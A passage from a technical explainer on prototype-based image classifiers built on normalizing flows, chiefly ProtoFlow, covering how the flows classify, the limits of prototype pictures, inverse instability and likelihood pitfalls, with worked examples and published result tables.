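The small network never has to run in reverse. It can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided that s is never zero.

If an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, and the small network computes s = 1 + x₁ and t = x₁², then s is 1.5 and t is 0.25. The layer keeps the first pixel and changes the second to 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.45, so its output is (0.5, 1.45). To invert the layer, we compute the same s and t from the first pixel and recover the second as (1.45 − 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.8.

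This layer left the first pixel unchanged, so the next one has to change it. If the next layer doubles the first value and subtracts the second from it, the result is z = (−0.45, 1.45). Real flows stack many such layers and mix the values between layers. ProtoFlow uses DenseFlow, which Grcić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2021) introduced in *Densely connected normalizing flows*. DenseFlow has 74 invertible modules, each with a coupling layer.

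Training adjusts the flow f so that the encodings of real images follow a simple distribution p_Z, usually a normal distribution around the origin. The probability density of an image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much the network stretches the space around x. In the example, the two layers stretch areas by factors of 1.5 and 2, so the determinant is 3. The standard normal density at (−0.45, 1.45) is about 0.050, which gives the image a density of about 0.15. Without the determinant, training could make every image look probable by squeezing them all toward the origin. Multiplying by the determinant cancels this advantage, because squeezing makes the determinant smaller.

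A prototype classifier built on a flow needs no separate decoder or reconstruction loss. An ordinary VAE decoder is not guaranteed to have an exact inverse, as *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) points out, but a plain flow maps an image to a point and back with no error except rounding. Only one image corresponds to each point, so that image is the right one to show for a prototype, even if it is ugly.

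The main drawback is that an invertible network can't reduce the number of dimensions. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues trained an invertible classifier on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Its encoding has 150,528 numbers, one for each color value of each pixel, compared with 2,048 in the final encoding of the conventional ResNet-50. The invertible classifier also has about twice as many weights as ResNet-50 and needs about twice as much computation.

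The lack of compression also affects explanations. An ordinary encoder can discard information it doesn't need, but a flow keeps everything, including the background and lighting, so a prototype has to specify these too. An exact picture of the prototype therefore includes details that may barely affect the label, and editing tests are still needed to tell which ones they are.

### Classifying with a flow

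A flow can classify images if each class has its own normal distribution in latent space. The classifier computes the density of an image under each class and picks the class with the highest density. If all the distributions have the same spread and all classes are equally common, this is the class whose center is closest to the image in latent space. Such a model is therefore a prototype classifier with one prototype per class.

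Mackowiak and colleagues credit Fetaya and colleagues with finding that flows classify natural images poorly when they are trained only to give images a high likelihood. This is because such training barely rewards a flow for separating the classes. Researchers report the likelihood in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one color value of one pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so at 3.5 bits each it takes about 10,750 bits. The label, one of ten, accounts for at most 3.3 of them, so a flow that ignored the labels completely would lose only about 0.001 bits per dimension.

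Mackowiak and colleagues' classifier, called IB-INN, therefore minimizes two losses:

L = L_X + β·L_Y

L_X rewards a high likelihood regardless of the label, and L_Y is close to the usual cross-entropy loss. Raising β from 1 to infinity, which leaves only L_Y, increased accuracy on ImageNet from 67.30% to 76.27%, not far below ResNet-50's 77.40%, but worsened the likelihood from 4.34 to 47.01 bits per dimension. Storing a color value without a model takes 8 bits, so a flow that needs 47 is a very poor model of what photographs look like.

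### ProtINN's noisy prototypes

ProtINN uses a pretrained IB-INN to classify images by their parts. It cuts each image into segments and passes them through the network. Peters clustered the resulting activations to get the prototypes. For a new image, ProtINN measures how similar the segments are to each prototype, and a single linear layer turns the similarities into class scores. Its explanations show the similarities and the layer's weights beside the pictures, so a user could notice a prototype that looks like one class but counts toward another. Peters tested ProtINN on ImageNet and acknowledged some loss of accuracy.

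The invertible network should have made the prototypes easy to draw. But according to Carmichael and colleagues, the inverted prototypes looked like noise, and Peters showed the prototypes' nearest neighbors instead.

If the inverse was working properly, the noise was an accurate picture of the prototype, because it was the only image that the network would encode at that point. It also showed that the prototype lay where no natural segment does. Clustering could easily produce such a point, because a cluster's center is an average, and in a space with thousands of coordinates it can be far from every member of the cluster. The nearest neighbor looks more plausible, but it is a picture of a different point. Unlike ProtoPNet's projection, displaying a neighbor doesn't change the prototype, so the classifier still compares segments with the original point.

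The pretrained network may also have been at fault. Peters couldn't reproduce IB-INN's published accuracy, and found that even points between the encodings of two samples produced very noisy pictures. Carmichael and colleagues had similar trouble when they tested the released ImageNet models:

| β | Bits per dimension, reported | Accuracy, reported | Accuracy, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34 | 67.30% | 25.30% |
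| 2 | 6.14 | 71.73% | 0.56% |
| 4 | 8.72 | 73.69% | 0.21% |
| 8 | 12.35 | 74.59% | 0.12% |
| 16 | 17.43 | 75.54% | 0.76% |
| 32 | 22.68 | 76.18% | 36.81% |
| ∞ | 47.01 | 76.27% | 74.40% |

Carmichael and colleagues used the published script to train the model with β = 8 for ten more epochs, and its accuracy stayed below 1%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time. A complaint on the project's GitHub page had been open since 2021.

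These near-chance scores look more like a fault in the released files or code than a failure of the method, especially as the last model nearly matched its published figure. But the cause is unknown, and that model is the only one with no likelihood loss, which makes it the least suitable for generating images. ProtINN is therefore weak evidence about invertible prototypes in general. Carmichael and colleagues decided not to build on IB-INN.

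### Why ProtoFlow's prototypes are distributions

ProtoFlow starts from a DenseFlow that has already learned the distribution of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 or 64 pixels on each side. DenseFlow usually has a single normal distribution in latent space. Carmichael and colleagues replaced it with ten for each class. Each is a prototype with a mean μ, a separate variance for every coordinate, and a weight w within its class.

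To classify an image, ProtoFlow applies Bayes' theorem, treating all classes as equally common beforehand:

P(y | x) = Σₖ wᵧₖ N(f(x); μᵧₖ, Σᵧₖ) / Σ꜀ Σₖ w꜀ₖ N(f(x); μ꜀ₖ, Σ꜀ₖ)

N is the density of a normal distribution with the given mean and covariance, k runs over the ten prototypes of a class, and c runs over the classes. The determinant from the change-of-variables formula is the same for every class, so it cancels.

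The class each prototype supports is fixed in advance, because no learned matrix connects prototypes to classes. If an image's density under one prototype rises while its densities under the others stay the same, the probability of that prototype's class always rises. A mismatch like the one in the 2018 network's last digit prototype can therefore arise here only if the prototype's picture looks like the wrong class.

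Carmichael and colleagues use a prototype of a blue jay to explain why they make prototypes distributions. If the prototype is one point, its picture doesn't show whether the color, the shape or the texture of the feathers matters. A distribution also has a width in every direction, and a small deviation lowers an image's likelihood much more in a narrow direction than in a wide one.

The widths of the prototypes can reverse a decision. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, class A has a prototype with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class B has one with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. An image encoded at 2 is closer to A's mean, but its density is 0.054 under A and 0.081 under B, so ProtoFlow would give B a probability of 60%. Someone who saw only exact pictures of the two means would wrongly expect A.

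Showing the mean is also problematic because typical points lie far from it (about 55 standard deviations in 3,072 dimensions), as with ProtoVAE's priors. Real images may therefore hardly ever come near it. ProtoFlow can also invert random points drawn from a prototype, and the resulting pictures look quite different from the picture of the mean.

### Exact in only one direction

Carmichael and colleagues call ProtoFlow exactly invertible, which is true if one encodes an image and then runs the network backward. A prototype's round-trip error is measured in the other direction, from a latent point to an image and back, and DenseFlow is not exact in that direction.

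A plain flow can't have more channels than its input provides, which limits what it can learn. DenseFlow, by Grcić and colleagues, therefore adds channels at several stages and fills them with random numbers, which it scales and shifts according to the image. This gives its latent space more dimensions than the image. When run in reverse, the network removes the added channels.

Many latent points therefore produce the same picture, and they differ only in the noise. When ProtoFlow inverts a prototype's mean, it discards the part that corresponds to the extra channels. Encoding the picture fills those channels with new random numbers, so the result is one of many possible encodings and almost never equals the mean.

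This may be harmless, since the picture is still a good one if the whole cloud lies well within the prototype's distribution. A distribution also seems a better target for such a cloud than a point. But the quality of the match is then not guaranteed and has to be measured. One could encode each prototype's picture a few hundred times, record the distances from the mean, and count how often the same prototype comes out as the most likely. Carmichael and colleagues don't report such a test.

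The noise also makes ProtoFlow's class probabilities for an image vary from one run to the next, so Carmichael and colleagues average over 100 random draws in testing, although the results level off after about 25. The likelihood is no longer exact either, because DenseFlow can only estimate a lower bound on it. Grcić and colleagues found that the estimate for one image varied by only about 0.01 bits per dimension, so the randomness is a small problem for likelihoods, but nobody has shown that it is a small problem for prototypes.

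### Training

The main loss is cross-entropy. Carmichael and colleagues add a consistency loss, which uses two randomly altered copies of an image, x′ and x″:

L_CR = −log p(x′ | ŷ(x″))

Here ŷ(x″) is the class that ProtoFlow predicts for the second copy. The loss is high if the first copy has a low density in that class. It is meant to make predictions stable under small changes to the image, but it also rewards high likelihoods directly.

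The diversity loss pushes the prototypes of a class apart. It is based on the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. For two normal distributions with variance 1 in every coordinate, its square is

H² = 1 − exp(−‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / 8)

H² becomes useless for training in a space with many dimensions. If the means differ by 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, H² is 1 − e^(−384), which a computer can't distinguish from 1. Moving either prototype slightly doesn't change the computed value, so training has no usable gradient. Carmichael and colleagues divide the exponent by the number of dimensions. The value in the example is then 1 − e^(−1/8), or about 0.12, and it rises as the means move apart.

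The formula for the total loss contains only these three terms, but the supplement adds that all the main results also used a likelihood loss. In an 11-epoch experiment on CIFAR-10, ProtoFlow with cross-entropy alone reached 69.72% accuracy and 34.17 bits per dimension. Adding the likelihood loss lowered accuracy to 61.70% but improved bits per dimension to 6.62. Using all the losses gave 59.66% and 8.62 bits. The full training lasted 150 epochs and reached much higher accuracy, so this ranking might not last, but the early results show the same trade-off between likelihood and accuracy as IB-INN.

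### Ten prototypes per class, or one?

Carmichael and colleagues measured how evenly the images were spread over the prototypes. They found the most likely prototype for each image, calculated the entropy of the resulting shares, and divided it by the logarithm of the number of prototypes. The score is 1 if every prototype gets the same number of images and 0 if one prototype gets them all. ProtoFlow scored 0.503 on CIFAR-10 and 0.666 on CIFAR-100. They took these scores as a sign of redundant prototypes.

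The redundancy looks almost complete. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and ProtoFlow has 100 prototypes for it. If each class used only one of its ten prototypes, the score would be log 10 / log 100 = 0.5. For CIFAR-100, with 1,000 prototypes, it would be log 100 / log 1,000 = 0.667. Other patterns could produce the same scores, but the classes within each dataset are equally large, so with these scores the images of one class can't be spread much over several prototypes. The diversity loss only keeps the prototypes apart and doesn't ensure that each one represents any images.

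This would explain why ProtoFlow can lose most of its prototypes without much harm. Carmichael and colleagues deleted those whose weight w fell below an automatically chosen threshold:

| Dataset | Prototypes deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0% | 99.39% | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 91.54% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 69.80% | 69.63% |

On CIFAR-100, 101 prototypes remain for 100 classes. On MNIST, mistakes on the 10,000 test images rise about sixfold, from 61 to 374, so some of the deleted prototypes were evidently needed to classify digits accurately.

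A prototype's weight is a poor measure of how much it matters. Carmichael and colleagues define the raw weights of a class so that their squares add up to 1, then apply softmax to get the final weights. Two raw weights can differ by at most √2, so the largest final weight is at most e^√2, or about 4.1, times the smallest. A factor of 4 is tiny compared with the differences in density that can build up over thousands of coordinates, so a prototype with the smallest possible weight could still be the most likely one for many images. Kjærsgaard and colleagues' rule for PanVAE, which deletes a prototype only if it is never the closest to any training image, seems safer. Pruning also matters for the explanations, because a user who looks through ten prototypes per class may be looking at nine that rarely affect the classification.

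### Accuracy, and what it can be compared with

Carmichael and colleagues compared ProtoFlow with earlier flow classifiers, using the published figures for each. IB-INN appears twice, once with only its classification loss and once with both losses.

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFlow | 91.54% | 3.95 | 69.80% | 5.03 |
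| IB-INN, classification loss only | 91.28% | 17.3 | 66.22% | 18.4 |
| IB-INN, both losses | 89.73% | 5.25 | 57.43% | 4.93 |
| Fetaya and colleagues | 84.00% | 3.53 | – | – |

ProtoFlow has the best combination of accuracy and likelihood. On CIFAR-10, it is about as accurate as the IB-INN trained without regard for likelihood, and it needs less than a quarter of the bits per dimension. Training it to classify still worsens its likelihood somewhat, since DenseFlow on its own reached 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ProtoFlow was 99.36% accurate, slightly below the 99.63% of FlowGMM, an earlier flow.

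The comparison with other prototype classifiers is less informative. ProtoFlow reached 91.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best earlier results for ProtoVAE and ProtoPNet were both just under 85%. But ProtoFlow began with a large network pretrained on ImageNet, and in testing it averaged over five altered copies of each image as well as the 100 noise draws. ProtoPNet's network was also pretrained, but ProtoVAE had only its small encoder. The results show that an invertible prototype classifier can be fairly accurate on small photographs, but not that invertibility or distributions made it more accurate. Classifiers without prototypes do much better, with up to 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100 in Carmichael and colleagues' list.

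On CUB-200, a standard dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoFlow reached 50.58% accuracy and ProtoPNet 76.42%. Both had ten prototypes per class and used photographs cropped to the bird. But ProtoFlow's images were 64 pixels on each side and ProtoPNet's were 224, so ProtoPNet's had about 12 times as many pixels, and bird species often differ in small markings. Carmichael and colleagues didn't train ProtoPNet at 64 pixels, so their results don't show how much of the 26-point gap comes from resolution. Someone choosing between the two in 2024 still faced this gap, because no pretrained DenseFlow was available for larger images and training one from scratch is slow. Grcić and colleagues needed about 310 hours on one GPU to train on ImageNet at just 32 pixels on each side.

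Besides the problem of resolution, Carmichael and colleagues had difficulty preventing overfitting on two datasets. ProtoFlow's accuracy was 59.80% on 102 kinds of flowers and 53.58% on breeds of cats and dogs. For the flowers it needed 13.5 bits per dimension, more than the 8 bits it takes to store the raw values. Each prototype is therefore a distribution in a latent space that describes new photographs of flowers very badly, whatever the prototype looks like as an image.

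### Flows since 2025

ProtoFlow seems to have no direct successor, but several newer systems reuse parts of its design for other purposes. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a flow with Gaussian prototypes to find abnormal images, but the flow works on features from a ResNet-18, so running it backward produces features, not an image. *DeMixPert* (2026) applies Gaussian prototypes in an invertible network to single cells. *EPIC* (2025) explains a trained image classifier by multiplying its features by an invertible matrix, which leaves the predictions unchanged but can't turn a prototype into an image. Blanchard and colleagues kept the Gaussian mixture but used a VAE instead of an invertible network.

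Flows have improved a great deal. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), interest in them declined around 2021 and 2022 and revived in 2025, when researchers at Apple introduced TARFlow, a flow built from transformers. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, report competitive image quality on ImageNet at up to 256 pixels, so flows in general are no longer limited to ProtoFlow's 64 pixels.

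Flows now generate better images but still don't classify them well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Flowing Backwards*, tested TARFlow as a classifier by checking which label would raise an image's likelihood fastest. At 64 pixels, it classified 39.97% of ImageNet images correctly. Training it to match the features of a pretrained vision model raised this to 57.02%. In a 256-pixel version trained without this feature matching, longer training improved the generated images but lowered the accuracy from 45.97% to 40.22%. One would expect this if the label makes up only a few of the thousands of bits in an image. A prototype classifier built on such a flow would still need a strong classification loss, and researchers would have to test how that loss affects the images.

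The new flows also give up some of the exactness that made flows attractive for prototypes. TARFlow trains on images with a little added noise, which *The Coupling Within* (2026) describes as a great help for generalization. Its inverse therefore produces slightly noisy images, and a separate step cleans them up by moving each image x̃ toward higher density:

x̂ = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p(x̃)

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The newer model by Chen, Gu and colleagues denoises repeatedly. The 256-pixel version in *Flowing Backwards* runs the flow on the codes of a VAE, so an ordinary decoder draws the final picture. For a prototype, the grainy x̃ would be the exact inverse, and the clean x̂ would be the picture that people prefer to look at. Encoding x̂ would generally give a different point from the prototype, and someone would have to measure how different.

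## What ProtoFlow's prototype pictures show

ProtoFlow can generate an image of a prototype by running backward from the mean of the prototype's distribution or from random points sampled from that distribution. Carmichael and colleagues tried both methods on two versions of the model, and in each version only one method produced good-looking images.

### Good means with bad samples, and the reverse

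Two versions of ProtoFlow were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, except that only one used the consistency loss, which rewards stable predictions when an image changes slightly. With this loss, the means of the prototypes gave fairly good pictures of airplanes, frogs and horses, but random samples from them were noise. Without it, the means were blurry and uninformative, but the samples looked like real images of the right class.

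Even the good means are only roughly recognizable. To explain one bird prototype, Carmichael and colleagues cut a bird-like figure out of the picture of its mean and showed it beside CIFAR-10 photographs they had hand-picked for their resemblance to it. The photographs make the bird easier to see, so this is weak evidence that people would recognize it without help.

Carmichael and colleagues first suspected that the consistency loss had changed how widely the prototypes spread, but they found no significant difference in the size of the covariances. They then measured the distance from each encoded image to the nearest prototype mean. In their plot, these distances run from about 65 to 95, and images lie significantly closer to the means in the version without the consistency loss. They think this helps explain why that version's samples look more realistic.

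A sample's direction from the mean must affect how clean its picture is, as well as its distance. In the version with the consistency loss, samples become cleaner when they come from closer to the mean. But the real images lie far from the mean and still decode to clean pictures, because each one decodes to itself. A random sample lies in a random direction from the mean, and in thousands of dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to the direction of any particular image.

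It is also unclear why the consistency loss moves images away from the means. The loss rewards a high likelihood, which should pull them closer. However, the likelihood also includes the determinant, so the flow can increase the likelihood by stretching the space around the images, even if this moves them farther from the means.

Carmichael and colleagues conclude that a single point can be misleading. Someone who saw only the means would prefer the version with the consistency loss, unaware that its prototypes consist mostly of noise. That version may also be less accurate. In the 11-epoch experiment on CIFAR-10, removing only the consistency loss raised accuracy from 59.66% to 64.48%, though longer training could change which version is more accurate.

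They also infer from the noisy samples that the regions around these prototypes are uninformative, at least to a human. This is a fair criticism of the prototypes as descriptions of a class, but it doesn't show that the classifier works badly. The classifier labels an image correctly whenever the image has a higher density under the prototypes of its own class than under those of other classes, even if the rest of the region is full of noise.

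### Why the mean is unlike its samples

Consider a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d coordinates. The squared distance of a sample from the mean is

r² = e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²

where eᵢ is the sample's offset in coordinate i. Each squared offset averages 1, so r² averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, r² is about 3,072 give or take 78, which makes r about 55.4 give or take 0.7. Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the mean, and the chance of one landing within 50 units is less than one in a trillion.

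The mean is still the point with the highest density. At distance r from the mean, the log density is lower by r²/2, so the density at the mean is about e^1,536 times the density at a typical sample. But the region near the mean has so little volume that samples almost never land there. They land in a thin shell that has far more volume.

A picture of the mean therefore shows a point that the classifier uses in its formula but that is far from both samples and real images. Training shapes the flow where the images are, so the image its inverse produces at the mean is largely a side effect. Whether that image looks like a frog or a blur, it tells a viewer little about the images that the prototype covers.

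The distances of 65 to 95 are larger than the 55 in this example, but they do not show that the images lie outside the shell. DenseFlow's noise channels give the latent space more than 3,072 dimensions, and the prototypes' standard deviations need not be 1. If they were 1, distances of 65 and 95 would be typical in 4,225 and 9,025 dimensions. A better measure would divide each offset by the prototype's standard deviation in that coordinate, then square the results and add them. For an image typical of the prototype, the total would be close to the number of dimensions.

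### Truncated samples

Ordinary samples from the version with the consistency loss were noise, so Carmichael and colleagues sampled from truncated distributions, which exclude points too far from the mean. Researchers often do this with other image generators to get better but less varied pictures. One figure shows the means of a ship, a frog and a cat prototype, each surrounded by samples truncated at one standard deviation.

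If this means that every coordinate stays within one standard deviation of the mean, the truncated samples would lie about 30 units from the mean in 3,072 dimensions, while ordinary samples lie about 55 units away. Any single coordinate of an ordinary sample falls within one standard deviation 68% of the time, but the chance that all 3,072 do is about 1 in 10^509. If the limit applied to the total distance instead, the truncated samples would be even closer to the mean. Either way, the figure shows a region where the prototype almost never produces samples, though it seems to show the prototype's range.

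Grcić and colleagues had used a milder form of the same trick for DenseFlow's pictures of faces, shrinking the latent distribution by a factor of 0.8. In the example, this would reduce the typical distance from 55 to 44, still well short of the shell. Shrinking the distribution is a reasonable way to make attractive pictures, but pictures meant to explain a classifier have to show the distribution it uses.

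The right amount of truncation also varies between datasets, and can vary between prototypes of the same class. Noise appeared at much tighter limits for cat and dog breeds than for CIFAR-100. At every limit, the CIFAR-10 samples were more distorted with the consistency loss than without it. Carmichael and colleagues suggest a better use for truncation, which is to fix the limit in advance and check whether the samples within it are informative. A series of pictures from the mean out to untruncated samples would show a user how quickly a prototype turns into noise.

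### Exact for images, not for prototypes

The word "Exactly" in the title of the ProtoFlow paper, *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, refers to the network's exact inverse. If ProtoFlow encodes an image and decodes the result, it recovers the same image. But if it decodes a prototype into an image and then encodes that image, DenseFlow's noise channels prevent it from recovering the prototype exactly.

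A one-pixel image is enough to show the effect. Let its value be a. The network adds a noise channel

b = 0.2 + 0.5e

where e is a fresh random number. (DenseFlow would calculate the 0.2 and the 0.5 from the image.) A later layer adds b to a, so the encoding is (a + b, b). Suppose a prototype has its mean at (1.5, 0.9). Running backward gives b = 0.9 and a = 0.6, and the network discards b and shows a pixel of 0.6.

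Encoding that pixel with e = 1 gives (1.3, 0.7), about 0.3 from the mean, and encoding it with e = −1 gives (0.3, −0.3), about 1.7 from the mean. Only e = 1.4 would give the mean. All these encodings decode to the same pixel, so the same picture can have different positions in latent space. The later layer has also carried the noise into the first coordinate, so ignoring the noise channel when comparing encodings wouldn't remove the error.

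Flows without extra channels have a smaller version of this problem. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and training adds a little random noise to make them continuous. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) mention in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the same image therefore gets a different encoding on every pass. Saving a prototype's picture as an ordinary image file also rounds its values, and the encoder may be sensitive to this rounding.

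Rounding can cause much larger errors inside the network. If ten coupling layers in a row multiply the same value by 0.1, the inverse multiplies any error by 10 billion, which turns an error of one ten-millionth into 1,000. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) found such failures in trained networks. They encoded and decoded images with Glow and Residual Flow, both trained on CIFAR-10. Glow uses coupling layers that scale and shift, as DenseFlow does, while Residual Flow has a different design.

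| Images | Glow, infinite errors | Glow, average error of the rest | Residual Flow, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (uniform) | 100% | – | 0.017 |

Residual Flow never failed completely, but it was less precise than Glow on CIFAR-10. Behrmann and colleagues also proved that there can be a global limit on how much the inverse amplifies errors for layers that only shift values, but not for layers that also scale them. Training for likelihood discourages tiny scales only around the training images, and ProtoFlow's prototype means lie well away from those images.

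In the worst case, a rounding error too small to affect the classifier could completely change a prototype's picture. Grcić and colleagues wrote a year later that the starting weights and the training loss keep the inverse of DenseFlow's convolution layers stable, but that claim doesn't cover its coupling layers. DenseFlow generates recognizable images, so its inverse can't be failing everywhere. But Behrmann and colleagues also saw failures on a flow's own samples, so instability might contribute to ProtoFlow's noisy samples.

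To separate rounding error from the effect of discarding the noise channels, one could decode a prototype, keep those channels, and run the network forward again. Any remaining distance from the prototype would come from rounding.

The closest published measurement is ProtoFlow's robustness score, which uses images from the dataset, not pictures of prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues added random noise to each image and checked whether its most likely prototype stayed the same. It did for 99.5% of images on MNIST, 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on CIFAR-100. This suggests that small shifts usually don't change an image's most likely prototype. But a high score doesn't mean the matches are correct. A classifier that gave every image the same prototype would score 100%, and the CIFAR-100 model scored 95.0% with an accuracy below 70%.

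### What a high likelihood rewards

ProtoFlow gives every image a density under every prototype, but an image can have a high density without closely resembling the prototype. Carmichael and colleagues found such a case when they ran a relevance ordering test like ProtoVAE's, but measured the density under a prototype instead of the class probability. The random starting image already had a high density, which fell quickly as they added the real pixels in random order.

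Earlier work on flows makes this result look even stranger. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of several kinds of images in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
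| Plain gray | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 |

Random pixels were extremely unlikely under Glow but scored highly under ProtoFlow. Glow's figures use the full likelihood, which multiplies the latent density by the determinant, whereas the ProtoFlow test used the latent density alone. A small determinant can make a random image unlikely overall even if its encoding lies in a dense region. The determinant cancels in ProtoFlow's class probabilities, so they too depend only on latent densities, which were surprisingly high for random pixels. High densities alone wouldn't make ProtoFlow label noise confidently, because its confidence depends on how the densities differ between classes.

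The full likelihood isn't a good measure of resemblance either. A Glow trained only on images of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its training images. The difference was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. Making images grayer raised their likelihood further. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the determinant caused the house numbers' high likelihood, but a Glow they trained with the same determinant for all images still assigned house numbers the higher likelihood.

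Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers to explain why a flow trained on pictures of clothes can also assign high likelihood to digits it has never seen. A layer gains likelihood if it can predict one set of pixels from the others, and neighboring pixels usually have similar colors. A flow can learn this pattern from clothes and apply it equally well to digits. When they displayed the latent encodings as images, the edges of the original pictures were still visible. They concluded that flows mostly encode an image's visual details rather than the objects it contains.

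In ProtoFlow, an image's closeness to a prototype could therefore depend as much on edges and color patterns as on whether the image shows a bird. ProtoFlow's classification loss should reduce this problem, since Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows can distinguish two sets of images when trained to do so.

But high accuracy doesn't ensure that the densities are meaningful. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested a flow classifier with one normal distribution per class. They blended pairs of images from different classes, such as a cat and a truck, pixel by pixel in varying proportions, then checked whether a threshold on the flow's likelihood would reject the blends. For 1,179 pairs from CIFAR-10, every blend passed, although the threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of the real test images. On MNIST,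 all the blends passed for only 0.5% of pairs.

To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of the digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier remained 98% accurate, but the blends now passed as real, as they had on CIFAR-10. So the failure came from the amount of detail unrelated to the class. A flow classifier is 99.999% sure of one class out of ten when the image's log-likelihood is about 20 bits higher under that class than under each of the others. Describing a CIFAR-10 image takes over 10,000 bits, and the total varies between images by much more than 20 bits.

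Kirichenko and colleagues have since made flows better at detecting unfamiliar images by restricting the networks inside the coupling layers, and by training flows on features from other networks instead of on pixels. Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021), in *InFlow*, added an attention mechanism that lets a flow detect outliers reliably without training on any. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) adopts the explanation based on local pixel correlations and tests the restricted flows on a different set of unfamiliar images. Such a detector could warn a ProtoFlow user about an input that resembles no prototype, but it wouldn't show what the prototypes represent.

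### Which features decided

When the picture of a ProtoVAE prototype is blurry, the cause may be the decoder, which has learned to average over images. ProtoFlow has no separately trained decoder and produces its pictures with an exact inverse. If that inverse is numerically stable and the picture of a prototype's mean is blurry, the cause is where the prototype lies in latent space, so a designer can focus on the prototype.

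A prototype's picture doesn't show whether the prototype matters. Carmichael and colleagues could delete about 90% of the CIFAR-100 prototypes and lose less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, yet the network's inverse would have produced equally exact pictures of the deleted prototypes and the remaining ones. Images were spread more evenly over the prototypes on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, with a diversity score of 0.606 on MNIST, equivalent to an even spread over about 16 of 100 prototypes.

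Nor does the picture show which of its features affect the label. Suppose two classes, A and B, have one prototype each, with means μ_A and μ_B and the same standard deviation σ in every coordinate. For an image encoded at z, the logarithm of the odds is

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (μ_A − μ_B) · (z − m) / σ²

where m is the midpoint between the two means, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Any coordinate in which the means agree drops out of the decision, but it still helps to determine both pictures.

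For example, let μ_A be (5, 2, 1), μ_B be (5, 2, −1) and σ be 1. An image encoded at (0, 9, 0.5) has log odds of 2 × 0.5 = 1 in favor of A, so the probability of A is 73%. Changing the image's first two coordinates would not affect this probability, even though they might control the background and the lighting, which could be the most noticeable things in the pictures. If the prototypes have different standard deviations, as they can in ProtoFlow, a coordinate can affect the probability even when the two means are equal in that coordinate.

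Carmichael and colleagues hoped that samples would show what a prototype represents, such as the color or the shape of a blue jay. If all the samples were blue but their shapes varied, blue would be part of the prototype. But if the samples of another species were also blue, color wouldn't help to tell the two apart. In the version with the consistency loss, ordinary samples are too noisy for this comparison.

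ProtoFlow's heatmaps show which parts of an image give the highest density under a prototype. To make one, the method averages all the training images into one blurry picture, pastes in a 4-by-4 patch from the image being explained, and calculates the density under the prototype. It repeats this across the image and highlights the top 5% of pixels. In the paper's examples, the heatmaps emphasize a bird's beak and a car's bumper. Adding pixels in the order given by the heatmaps raised the density much faster than adding them at random.

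The ProtoFlow paper describes this patch-based method as approximate and post hoc, meaning that it explains a classification after the fact and isn't part of it. The method treats patches as independent, although the network uses the whole image at once. It also tests each patch in a picture unlike any real photograph. It measures the density under one prototype, although the label depends on a comparison between classes. Measuring how a patch changes the difference between the log densities of two classes would come closer to what the classifier does.

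One could also use the inverse to test which features the classifier relies on. This would mean encoding an image, moving the encoding along μ_A − μ_B, the direction that changes the odds in the simple two-class case, and decoding the result. If a beak grew longer as the label changed, beak length would probably matter. If the label changed but nothing visible did, the classifier would depend on something people can't see.

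Carmichael and colleagues similarly decoded points on straight lines between pairs of encoded images. The objects and backgrounds changed smoothly, and the pictures near the class boundaries kept the structure of an object but few details that distinguish the classes. However, moving along such a line changes everything that differs between the two images, including the background, so it doesn't isolate the features that decide the label.

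## ProDG: pictures generated for an already trained classifier

Networks like ProtoVAE and ProtoFlow have to be trained as prototype classifiers from the start. Most image classifiers in use are ordinary networks without prototypes, and their owners can't always share the training images, for example because these are medical records. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates prototype pictures for such a network without retraining it or using its training data. It makes the pictures with FLUX.1-schnell, a general-purpose text-to-image generator.

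### Channels as prototypes

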